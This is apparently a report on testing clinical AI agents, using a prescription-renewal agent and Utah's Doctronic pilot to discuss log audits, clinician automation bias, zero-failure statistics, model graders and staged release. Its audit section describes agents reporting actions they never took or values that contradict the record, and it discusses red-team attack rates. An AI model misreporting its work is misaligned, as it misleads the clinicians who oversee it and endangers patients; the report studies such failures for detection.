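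AI systems seem far more likely to make unsafe decisions on the way to an acceptable diagnosis when a case unfolds over several days. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replayed 300 cases and asked AI systems what to do at each stage, using only the information available by then. Among runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, the share with at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm was 55.2% for cardiology cases from a Chinese hospital, 76.2% for cases from a US hospital and 39.6% for a public set of cases.

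In most of these failures, the system omitted an urgent action or reached a conclusion too early. The systems only made recommendations, and they ranged from GPT-5.6 Sol to much weaker models, so 55.2% doesn't predict the failure rate of a good product. The raters also knew the final diagnosis, which can make an earlier decision look worse than it was, although they had been told to judge it on the evidence available at the time. Even if the true rate were half as high, a correct diagnosis would be poor evidence that the patient had been safe up to that point.

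### Auditing an agent's steps

Before an auditor can compare the agent's steps with a set of acceptable plans, clinicians have to agree which steps the agent must take, which must come before others and which it must never take. The renewal agent may read the medication list and the kidney test in either order, as long as it reads both before sending anything. In a borderline case, a 30-day renewal and a referral to a clinician might both be reasonable.

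The audit also has to cover what the agent tells people. Cao and colleagues check whether an agent's actions follow the rules, whether it describes those rules correctly, whether it reports data accurately and whether it did what it says it did. For the renewal agent, the last check means comparing "I have sent your prescription" with the log of tool calls. *MedHarnessBench* (Tang and Wang, 2026) also scores whether an agent confirms that a change took effect. It gives no credit for merely reading evidence or calling a checking tool, because an agent can do either and ignore the result.

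Reading thousands of logs by hand would take too long, so Ghafouri tested how much of the work can be automated. She took 193 correct runs and made 416 copies, each with one deliberate fault. Three kinds of checker then examined them: the benchmark's grader, which has the right answers; a set of fixed rules; and six language models, which voted.

| Fault | Benchmark's grader | Fixed rules | Majority of six models |
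|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped laboratory check | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Right number, wrong unit | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Action reported but never carried out | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Reported value contradicts the record | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| All 416 faults | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The grader missed all 38 skipped laboratory checks because the final order was still correct. The rules and the models together caught 97% of the faults without an answer key, so a hospital could also use them on live cases, which have none.

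When the models were given only the final answer, they could not tell faulty runs from correct ones and flagged 56% of the correct runs. Giving them the record system's replies helped a great deal. Adding the agent's reasoning did not improve their overall performance and made them worse at spotting misreported values, perhaps because a fluent explanation is persuasive. The one model with extra medical training missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five missed none.

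If 1% of runs contained a fault, three quarters of the warnings from the strongest single model would be false alarms. The experiment also used artificial faults, one per run, and real mistakes may be messier. A manufacturer could reasonably let rules and models sort the logs, but clinicians should still read a random sample of the runs that neither has flagged.

### Why testing the parts is not enough

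In the metformin example, the laboratory system, the model and the pharmacy connection could each have passed their own tests. The harm came from how they worked together. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, argue that this is a general problem with agents, and that developers have to validate whole sequences of actions in realistic conditions. They identify five assumptions of ordinary software testing that agents strain:

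- **The same test gives the same result.** An agent may take a different path each time, so testers have to decide how much variation is acceptable.
- **Evidence about the parts supports claims about the whole.** Agents often fail in the connections between the model, its memory, its tools and its users.
- **Requirements are exact.** "Escalate when appropriate" is harder to test than "reject a date in the future".
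- **The test environment is stable.** A real agent meets changing records, slow systems and unpredictable people.
- **Correctness before release lasts.** An agent's behaviour can drift as its memory, software or workflow changes.

Software engineers could fairly object that they have tested connections between components for decades. Mirto and colleagues accept this and still consider tests of the parts necessary. Such tests take little effort and show where a fault is. If the pharmacy connection drops every tenth order, a developer will find that sooner by testing the connection than by watching the agent handle complete requests.

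The paper offers limited evidence for its main claim. It maps 262 publications by topic without judging their quality, and its case studies are constructed. The map does show which topics have had little research, since 105 of the publications are mainly about agents' behaviour and only 14 about whether evidence stays valid over time.

Experiments on the harness, the software around the model, support the argument more directly. *MedicalHarness* (2026) tested combinations of models and harnesses on medical tasks. The harness and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variation in results, and no harness was best for every model and task. Tang and Wang gave eight agents extra software for tracking the workflow, checking actions and enforcing permissions. The added software raised the chance of success within three attempts in 19 of 24 combinations of agent and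 test environment.

### Does a clinician's approval make the agent safe?

Many proposals rely on a clinician to catch the agent's mistakes. Whether that works depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it independently. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites research from aviation, medicine and the military that found people skip such checks more often when they have a lot to attend to. This could affect a clinician who has 80 renewals to approve before lunch.

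*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians on dermatology questions. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI system's answers with their sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

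For an approval step, the more relevant cases are those in which the physician was right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of these 48 cases (65%). They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The gap is very large, though it comes from only 48 cases. Physicians might therefore miss an agent's error more often when it cites a real but outdated kidney test than when it cites nothing.

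Suppose a clinician reviews all of the renewal agent's dangerous renewals, using the earlier invented figure of 20 a year. If the clinician caught 65% of them, 7 would still get through, and at 35%, 13 would. Dermatology questions are a rough guide to prescription reviews, so the real rates could be better or worse. The physicians in the study had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. A clinician who starts from the agent's draft may well find it harder to disagree.

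Other studies found that people accept wrong advice, at varying rates. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts using an image-analysis tool gave up a correct judgment for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (7%). Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the errors larger. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the tool was right, so it can't be compared directly with the dermatology figures. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Chen and colleagues cite a real deployment in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations reached the final clinical documentation.

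Clinician approval is therefore a partial safeguard, and a manufacturer should not claim that it catches nearly all errors without measuring how many it catches. It catches none in cases that no clinician sees. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, point out that when an AI works independently and passes only difficult cases to a doctor, the arrangement depends on the AI recognising its own limits. In the metformin example the AI failed to do so, so even a perfect reviewer would have made no difference.

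### Testing the clinician and the agent together

A manufacturer can measure the catch rate in a simulation where clinicians review the agent's drafts on their usual screen, at a realistic pace, without knowing which drafts contain planted errors. Some errors should be obvious, and others should come with a plausible source, such as the ten-month-old kidney test. Most drafts should be correct, because people who find an error in every second case will stay more alert than they would at work.

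The study also needs comparison groups. Researchers could randomly assign similar cases to clinicians working alone, clinicians reviewing the agent's drafts and the agent working alone. They should report the share of unsafe drafts that clinicians stopped, the share of good drafts that they wrongly rejected and the time they took, because a single accuracy figure could look high even if clinicians stopped few of the unsafe drafts.

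Suppose clinicians review 400 draft prescriptions, of which 20 are unsafe. They stop 12 of the unsafe drafts and wrongly reject 19 of the 380 good ones. They are right in 373 of the 400 cases (93%), but they let 8 unsafe prescriptions through. If they had approved every draft without reading it, they would have been right in 95% of cases.

Handovers from the agent to a clinician need their own test. When the agent escalates a case, the clinician may read only its summary, and Goodman and Morgan warn that either too little or too much information can obscure a problem. Testers could give some clinicians the summary and others the full record, then compare their decisions. If those with the summary miss a drug interaction that the others find, the summary is unsafe even if every sentence in it is true.

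The test should also continue after a clinician has rejected a draft. Chen and colleagues stopped AI systems at their first error in 150 cases and compared two kinds of feedback. A simple instruction to reconsider fixed the error 24.8% of the time, while a full correction that named the problem, the right action and the reason fixed it 73.6% of the time. But full corrections were followed by new potentially unsafe decisions within the next two stages 30.2% of the time, compared with 19.7% for simple instructions to reconsider. A hospital that gives clinicians only a "reject" button should expect many errors to come back, and one that lets them explain the problem still needs someone to check the agent's next draft.

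## How many tests are enough for a release decision?

A manufacturer that runs all of these tests and sees no failures may still not know whether it has run enough. The number it needs depends on how rare the failure has to be.

### What a clean result rules out

Let *p* be the share of requests on which the renewal agent does something unsafe. The chance that one randomly chosen request goes well is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* independent requests all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When that chance is below 5%, a clean result would take unusual luck, and statisticians consider such a high *p* ruled out with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves open:

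upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is above 30

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Unsafe renewals per 10,000 at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 4,507 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 299 | 1% | 100 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 1 |

The last column is the failure rate times the number of renewals. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same formula, but only as a first approximation for independent requests under fixed conditions. The true number of unsafe renewals may be far below the limit. The manufacturer would need 5,990 clean trials to rule out the earlier example's rate of one unsafe renewal in 2,000.

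The rule also applies when every attempt succeeds. Lee and colleagues attacked GPT-5 five times and succeeded each time, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%.

With 1 failure in 299 trials, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 1.6%. To bring it back below 1%, the manufacturer would need 473 trials with no more than that one failure. It has to choose between the zero-failure and one-failure rules before the test. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing a 299-trial test, but if the manufacturer repeats the test ten times and reports the best result, the chance rises to 40%. The zero-failure rule is also more likely to reject a good product. An agent that fails once in 1,000 requests would fail the 299-trial test 26% of the time, compared with 8% for the 473-trial test.

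Showing that one version is safer than another takes many more trials. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that testers need about 3,679 trials of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how language models adapt to a user's state, one arrangement produced 6 safety failures in 72 cases and the other produced 1, but even that difference could have been due to chance.

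### Succeeding every time

A patient who gets 90 days of tablets at a time will make eight requests in about two years. If the agent handles each request correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all eight right for 66% of patients (0.95⁸). Likewise, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 20-step task without an error 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

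Real runs are often not independent, as *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns, so testers need to repeat each case and count the successes. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. It did some tasks very reliably and others badly. If every attempt had had an independent 66.5% chance of success, it would have completed almost none of the tasks all 20 times.

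A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, succeeded in 51.7% of single attempts. It completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time. If a hospital could identify the unreliable tasks, it could work around failures like those of Claude Opus 5 by sending those tasks to a clinician, but with Qwen3.8-27B it would have to send about 89% of them.

A benchmark that runs each case once can't distinguish a reliable success from a lucky one. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 24 tasks had at least one success in five runs, but only 12 of them succeeded in all five. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, with the majority verdict over 20 runs. The verdict from one run differed from the majority verdict for about 7.5% of prompts, and using three runs reduced that to 5%.

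### Paraphrases and patient groups

Repeating or paraphrasing a case shows how consistent the agent is, but it adds little evidence about other patients. If a tester takes 30 patient records and words each request in ten ways, the agent will face 300 requests but only 30 clinical problems. An agent that overlooks a specialist's letter will probably overlook it however the patient words the request.

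Kaur uses a standard correction for such groups:

effective number of trials = *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*]

Here *m* is the number of versions of each case, and *ρ* measures how similar the results are within a case, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If *ρ* is 0.1, the 300 requests provide as much information as about 158 independent ones, and the true failure rate could be as high as roughly 1.9% even if no failures are observed. If *ρ* is 1, they are equivalent to only 30 independent requests, and the limit rises to 9.5%. These limits are approximate, and Kaur recommends using a statistical model that accounts for the grouping in the final report.

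*Please Reach Out* (2026), a study of how language models respond to people who disclose mental health problems, takes the cautious approach. The researchers rephrased each questionnaire item five times, averaged the results into 42 symptom groups and analysed only those 42 numbers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends adjusting the margin of error for the similarity observed within each group. But the usual formula for a margin of error gives zero when there are no failures, so five clean runs would look like proof. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases.

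Clinical failures seem to concentrate in particular cases. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on RadSaFE-200, a set of clinical questions. More than half of the models made a high-risk error on each of the 15 worst questions. A tester with a fixed budget will therefore usually learn more from ten new cases than from ten new wordings of existing cases, although some paraphrases are needed to find failures that depend on wording.

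Patient groups need their own samples for a similar reason. If the agent passes 3,000 independent cases, its overall failure rate is probably below 0.1%. But if only 60 of those patients had severe kidney disease, the failure rate for that group could plausibly be as high as 4.9%. Bringing that limit below 1% takes 299 cases from the group without a failure, and six such groups would need 1,794. Smaller samples also leave more uncertainty when there are some failures. Human raters in *PresenceBench* found 13 failures in 360 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.9% to 6.1%. For one of the models tested, they found 3 in 90, a similar rate, but the interval was 0.7% to 9.4%.

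According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), FDA's list of groups to compare includes demographics, dialects, accents and literacy levels. Tests of the renewal agent would also need to compare clinical groups, such as pregnant patients and people who take many drugs. Testing every combination is impossible, so the manufacturer has to choose the groups in which a wrong renewal is most likely or most harmful.

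### Random cases and chosen ones

Deliberately testing risky cases can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose that 5% of renewal requests come with a reason to refuse, such as an outdated kidney test, and that the agent can make an unsafe renewal only in those. If it passes all 299 tests on such requests, it probably fails in less than 1% of them, and therefore in less than 0.05% of all requests, or one in 2,000. Ruling out that failure rate with ordinary requests would take 5,990 tests. This method works only if the hospital knows how common risky requests are and the test cases are a fair sample of them.

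An attacker also chooses cases, but looks for the single worst one. If one possible message in 10,000 makes the agent ignore a warning sign, a test with 2,995 random messages will miss it 74% of the time. As Kaur shows, a clean result on one mix of inputs puts no limit on the failure rate for a different mix unless something links the two. The manufacturer can't assume such a link when somebody is searching for inputs that make the agent fail.

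An attack that works 2% of the time has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). To keep that chance below 5%, the manufacturer would have to reduce the success rate per attempt to about 0.05%. Both figures are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that attempts are independent. In CAISI's experiment, success over 25 attempts rose less than independence would predict, but an attacker who learns from each failure could do better than the formula suggests.

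The manufacturer can still make a narrower claim, limited to a stated type of tester and amount of effort. Kaur argues that an expert who sends 100 messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial, because the messages depend on one another. For a new trial, another tester must start afresh, knowing nothing of the earlier attempts. Ten such testers who each send 100 messages have therefore run 10 trials, not 1,000. If all ten fail, the chance that a similar tester would succeed with the same effort could still be as high as 26%. Getting that figure below 5% would take 59 trials, all unsuccessful.

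The testers also have to show that they can find a weakness when there is one. Kaur recommends a positive control, which for the renewal agent could be a copy with a known flaw. In one of Kaur's invented examples, testers break an unsafe system in 90% of campaigns and an acceptable one in 10%. The testers are then nine times as likely to fail against the acceptable system as against the unsafe one, so a single failed campaign is strong evidence that a system is acceptable. If they broke acceptable systems in 85% of campaigns, they would be only 1.5 times as likely to fail, and a failed campaign would be weak evidence. The rate for acceptable systems is hard to measure because nobody can be sure that a reference system is acceptable.

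### Setting the pass mark

A manufacturer that knows how many trials a limit requires still has to decide what the limit should be. CHAI describes the values in its testing framework as reference points rather than pass marks. For one general test of agent safety, it warns against using 60% as a target just because none of the 16 agents tested scored higher. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that FDA's August discussion paper does not explain how manufacturers should derive their acceptance criteria.

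Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that FDA has suggested comparing a product with either a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care or a median clinician in practice. DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) adds that FDA has left open whether generalists or specialists should set the standard. The agency also suggests that a product meant to assist clinicians might be judged on how well the clinician and product perform together.

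It makes sense to compare the renewal agent with a typical clinician, since patients would otherwise depend on one. If clinicians make an unsafe renewal in 1 case in 200 and the agent in 1 in 250, replacing them seems to help patients, but a fault in the agent can affect everyone with the same kind of record, whereas a clinician's bad habit affects only their own patients. The agent might also make fewer errors overall but more deadly ones. Detecting a difference this small would take tens of thousands of cases.

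A consensus panel is better suited to writing the answer key than to setting the pass mark. Clinicians often disagree, so if the agent had to match the panel in 99% of cases, every individual doctor might fail the same test. The 91% agreement in Utah's pilot is hard to interpret because it came without a figure for how often two physicians agree on the same renewals. A manufacturer could have several clinicians answer the panel's cases independently and use their scores as the baseline.

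An absolute limit depends on the severity of the harm and the number of patients. At 40,000 renewals a year, a limit of one death in 10,000 renewals would allow four deaths a year. A limit of one in a million would allow one death in 25 years, but confirming it directly would take almost three million clean trials. Testers can confirm it indirectly by testing for unsafe renewals instead of deaths. If at most 1 in 1,000 unsafe renewals of a drug is fatal, testers only need to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 renewals is unsafe, which takes 2,995 clean trials. The medical estimate has to be sound, because if it is too low, the risk of death could exceed the limit even when the system passes the test.

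Severity can also determine how strong the evidence must be. Kaur imagines a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and initially thinks a system is equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable. If "unsafe" means a 1% failure rate and "acceptable" means 0.5%, the regulator needs 915 trials without a failure. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it needs 9,204. Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence for harms too rare to test at any feasible scale. For the renewal agent, that could be proof that ordinary software blocks the dangerous order whatever the model outputs.

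The most defensible pass mark for the renewal agent probably combines these approaches by setting an absolute limit for each severe harm and requiring the agent to do at least as well as a typical clinician on everything else. A single score weighted by severity would be simpler, but it would let enough avoided headaches make up for a death.

### Language models as graders

Manufacturers will want a language model to do most of the grading. Innolitics, a consultancy that builds such graders for its clients, reports that FDA's paper allows for this, but that FDA would expect the grading model to be as independent of the manufacturer and the model developer as a human grader. Innolitics suggests having people grade 1,000 of 10,000 reports and training a model on their grades to grade the rest.

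The evidence on how well these graders agree with clinicians is mixed. Physicians disagreed with SDBench's judge on 5 of 112 diagnoses, although with a sample of that size the true disagreement rate could be about 10%. CHAI cites a study outside medicine in which model graders found 95% of the errors that people had marked in agents' work. But in Ghafouri's clinical experiment, a vote of six models caught only 35% of the values that contradicted the patient's record. A grader may therefore be suitable for some kinds of error but not others.

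An overall score is a poor measure of a grader when failures are rare, as it was for the clinicians who reviewed draft prescriptions. The table shows an invented test in which clinicians would judge 100 of 10,000 results unsafe.

| | Unsafe, according to clinicians | Safe, according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Grader flags the result | 90 | 198 |
| Grader passes the result | 10 | 9,702 |

The grader agrees with the clinicians 97.9% of the time, but it flags 288 results, which makes the failure rate look like 2.9% when it is really 1%. If the manufacturer knows the catch rate (90%) and the false alarm rate (2%), it can correct the estimate:

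true failure rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

This gives (2.88% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%), or 1%.

To measure those two rates, clinicians should grade a sample without seeing the grading model's verdicts. A random sample of 300 results would contain only about three unsafe ones, too few to estimate the catch rate, so the manufacturer should add results with known errors of each important kind. If the grading model flags all 100 errors of one kind, its catch rate for that kind is probably at least 97%. At least two clinicians should grade each result, since the grading model can't be expected to agree with clinicians more often than they agree with each other.

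A weak grader also raises the zero-failure limit. If a grader that catches 35% of misreported values finds none in 299 runs, the true rate could be almost 3% instead of 1%. Adding more models may not help much, because strong models in RadSaFE-200 tended to agree on the wrong answer to the questions that misled individual models.

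## When should real patients and clinicians enter the testing?

Patients' records can enter the testing early, because a hospital can run last year's renewal requests through the agent without changing anybody's care. Patients themselves should enter after the agent has passed its simulated tests, and at first a clinician should check each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Deciding when to drop that check is harder, and in Utah, state officials and the medical licensing board have disagreed about it since the spring.

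### Five kinds of clinical evidence

FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, lists five ways to find out how a product performs in real care. The table applies them to the renewal agent, ordered from least to most rigorous according to Innolitics.

| Approach | How the hospital could run it | Risk to patients |
|---|---|---|
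| Retrospective evaluation | Give the agent 3,000 past requests and compare its decisions with the clinicians' | Loss of privacy |
| Shadow deployment | Let the agent decide on today's requests, but hide its decisions from everyone involved in care | Almost none |
| Standardised patients | Have trained actors ask for renewals from a script | None |
| Clinician adjudication | Have clinicians judge the agent's decisions on real requests | Low if they judge before the prescription goes out, higher if they judge afterwards |
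| Prospective study | Follow patients who use the agent and compare them with similar patients who don't | The highest of the five, since the agent's mistakes can reach them |

FDA doesn't suggest that every product needs a prospective trial, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the agency has not said how much evidence each level of risk would require. The maker of the renewal agent therefore can't tell from FDA's discussion paper which of the five it would need.

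Past requests contain the gaps and contradictions that benchmark writers tend to remove. A retrospective evaluation could show, for example, how often the agent overlooks a letter with an instruction to stop a drug. But the agent can't ask the patients in past cases new questions. The clinician's original decision may also have been wrong, so somebody has to review each case where the agent and the clinician disagree.

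When Doctronic applied to Utah, it offered a study of this kind, in which its scientists compared the AI's conclusions with those of clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The company's proposal, included in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026), reports that the top diagnosis matched in 81% of visits and the treatment plan in 99.2%. Experts reviewed the visits where the diagnoses differed and preferred the AI's performance in 36.1% of them. The proposal also reports no clinical hallucinations, but finding none in 500 visits is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6%.

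These are good results for urgent care, but the study didn't test renewals. A system can recognise a sinus infection and still miss that a ten-year-old prescription has become unsafe. Perrone (2026) notes in the Associated Press report *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the paper had not been independently reviewed. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch.

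Shadow deployment could have provided such data. The invented hospital handles 40,000 renewals a year, so the agent would receive about 3,300 requests in a month. If clinicians checked every decision and found none unsafe, the upper limit on the failure rate would be just under 0.1%. Comparing the agent's decisions with the clinicians' own and checking only the disagreements would take less work, but it would miss any mistake they both made.

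A month of shadow testing would also reveal practical problems, such as laboratory results that arrive overnight. Because the agent's orders and messages stay hidden, it would not show what happens after the agent acts, such as a pharmacy rejecting an order or a patient misunderstanding a message. The hospital also needs a rule for when the agent detects a danger that the clinician has missed, such as an allergy. Staff should act on the warning, even though the agent will then have influenced the care it is being compared with.

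Actors can test how the agent handles a conversation. The testers wrote the script, so they know the "patient" has black stools and can see whether the agent's questions reveal this. They can vary how the actor describes the symptom, or have the actor hide it to get the tablets sooner. But sessions with actors are hard to run in large numbers, and an agent that passes 59 in a row could still have a failure rate of 5%. A script also includes only the problems its writers thought of.

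Clinician adjudication uses real requests, but reviewers who see the agent's answer first may accept it too readily. Having some of them decide without seeing it would help, but they would still lack any information the agent failed to collect. If the agent never asked about bleeding, a reviewer who reads only its notes cannot tell whether the patient is bleeding.

Only a prospective study can measure whether patients end up better or worse off, including those who would otherwise have run out of tablets, but it needs a great many patients. Suppose 1% of patients a year have a serious drug-related injury under ordinary care, and the agent raises this to 1.5%. A study would need about 6,100 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase, by the method Kaur uses to compare two versions of a system. The manufacturer might well replace the foundation model before such a study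 ended.

### How Utah staged its release

Utah and Doctronic signed their agreement in October 2025, and the service opened to patients in January 2026. During the pilot, the state's licensing division will not act against the company for letting software authorise renewals, or against a physician merely for being the named prescriber. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also exempted Doctronic from the usual telehealth duty to keep a medical record and give the patient access to it. Federal law still applies, and patients keep their right to sue. Doctronic's executives would not tell Perrone whether they had asked FDA for permission.

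A patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and answers questions about side effects, other drugs and recent changes in health. The system checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription for $4. Medical Economics (2026) reports that patients can have a free video visit with a physician if the AI doesn't clear their request.

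The agreement reduces physician review over three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Later accounts describe a stricter rule. According to Medical Economics, physicians must review the first 250 decisions in each group of drugs before the AI can work alone in that group. Deseret News (2026) reported in April that the system had not yet reached 250 refills in all nine groups, which range from heart drugs to eye drops.

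The difference between the two rules is large. If no errors turn up in 250 reviews, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or about 480 unsafe renewals a year at the invented hospital. If those 250 reviews are spread across all nine groups, each group gets about 28 on average, and its error rate could be as high as 10% even if no errors turn up. Even 250 reviews per group may be too few for the riskiest drugs. The original list put flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, in the same group as common cholesterol drugs, so 250 error-free reviews might have included hardly any flecainide.

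If physicians found no mistakes in a further 1,000 reviews, the limit for all 1,250 would fall to 0.24%. But patients in the second phase may already have the tablets when a physician finds a mistake.

The agreement also sets no minimum for anything Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials promised that the second phase would begin only after "consistent safety" in the first, but they did not define the term. They will therefore have to decide what counts as safe after seeing the results.

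### The medical board's objection

In a letter to the state, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for an immediate suspension. Their main clinical argument is that every refill needs a fresh assessment, because patients who keep renewing without one can stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. Perrone dates the letter to March, when the board questioned the pilot's director at a meeting, but the letter is dated 20 April. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) backed the board in May.

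The state refused the next day, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That is a good answer to the claim that patients were in danger in April, but it doesn't address whether the first phase would produce enough evidence to justify the second.

Daniel Aaron, a law professor at the University of Utah who also has a medical degree, raised this problem in KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). He saw flaws in how Doctronic collects data and feared that the pilot could harm patients without teaching anyone much. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, found little information about the system's performance and no plan for an independent evaluation, according to the summary of her commentary in Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

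Utah has since started a third-party evaluation, removed one drug from the list and tightened the requirements on access to health records, according to *Healthcare AI*, its slides for the board.

### What the pilot has found so far

Doctronic has publicly cited 97% agreement with human doctors, while its physicians' first reviews gave the 91% mentioned earlier. The numbers can both be right, because a second physician looked at the case when the first didn't approve a renewal and asked for more information. Fierce Healthcare reports that in 97% of cases at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate. This way of counting is generous, since if two physicians each independently approved only 83% of renewals, at least one of them would approve 97% (1 − 0.17²).

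According to the state's slides, reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other. This is the right comparison, but the slides give no percentages.

In October, the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and KUER published more data, which Doctronic had reported to the state. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives the main figures. Patients made 2,317 refill requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, about a quarter. In the first five months, however, the AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The two figures probably count different things, since some requests may have ended before the AI reached a decision because the patient gave up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that wasn't on the list.

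In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, there was a safety concern and both reviewers disagreed with the AI. If the 97% figure covers the same renewals, those 13 are the other 3%, which implies about 430 reviewed renewals and a plausible true rate of 1.6% to 5.1%. This reconstruction is rough, but the 13 cases clearly contradict the 1.2% limit's assumption of a clean record.

Doctronic reports no adverse events. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in an update that none of the disagreements reported by then involved more than a minor-to-moderate risk. The same update included the outside red team's general finding of potential vulnerabilities. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's data for the state.

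The pilot was still in its first phase in August. If every drug group needs 250 completed renewals, the total is 2,250, which would take almost three years at the pace of the first nine months. The agreement was for 12 months and allowed one extension of up to 12 more. Nonalgorithmic described the service as still open on 19 November, so the state has presumably extended it. Unless many more patients sign up, the pilot may end before it collects the evidence its rules require for the less common drug groups.

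Utah is expanding the programme anyway. In October it added three pilots, covering first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, has three stages of physician review, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). First prescriptions are harder than renewals because no clinician has already decided that the drug suits the patient. This time the state announced outside evaluators together with the pilots (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026).

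### Should closer monitoring make up for weaker evidence?

The FDA has asked whether it could make a similar trade-off nationwide, accepting more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks at release if the manufacturer monitors the product more closely afterwards. Innolitics lists three forms of monitoring under discussion: repeating the original benchmarks, having independent clinicians review a sample of real cases, and watching for gradual changes in performance.

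Innolitics strongly supports the idea. It argues that a study before release covers one version of a product in one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a company that has no sales yet. Monitoring continues for as long as the product is in use and can reveal failures that nobody predicted. The consultancy helps manufacturers get products through FDA review, so it has an interest in lighter requirements, but its point about changing versions is strong.

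The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy adds that waiting can also harm patients. It cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. It also notes that pharmacists in most states are already allowed to give emergency refills based only on dispensing history. The office concluded that the value of the pilot's data would probably outweigh the remaining risk.

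The 125,000 deaths are weak support for this pilot, because patients stop taking drugs for many reasons, including cost and side effects, and quicker renewals solve only some of these problems. About three months in, the office had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. It also accepts that emergency refills are an imperfect comparison. The pilot covers long-term treatment, where recent test results matter most.

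Both sides may be overstating how much they must give up. Shadow deployment tests the agent on live requests, at the pace of ordinary work, before any patient depends on it. Skipping it saves a manufacturer a few months at most. The bargain makes more sense for questions that only real use can answer, such as whether patients take their tablets more regularly, and for versions of the product that don't exist yet.

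### Which failures would monitoring catch in time?

Monitoring protects patients only if it detects failures before they cause harm. The table gives a rough assessment for the renewal agent.

| Failure | How monitoring could find it | In time? |
|---|---|---|
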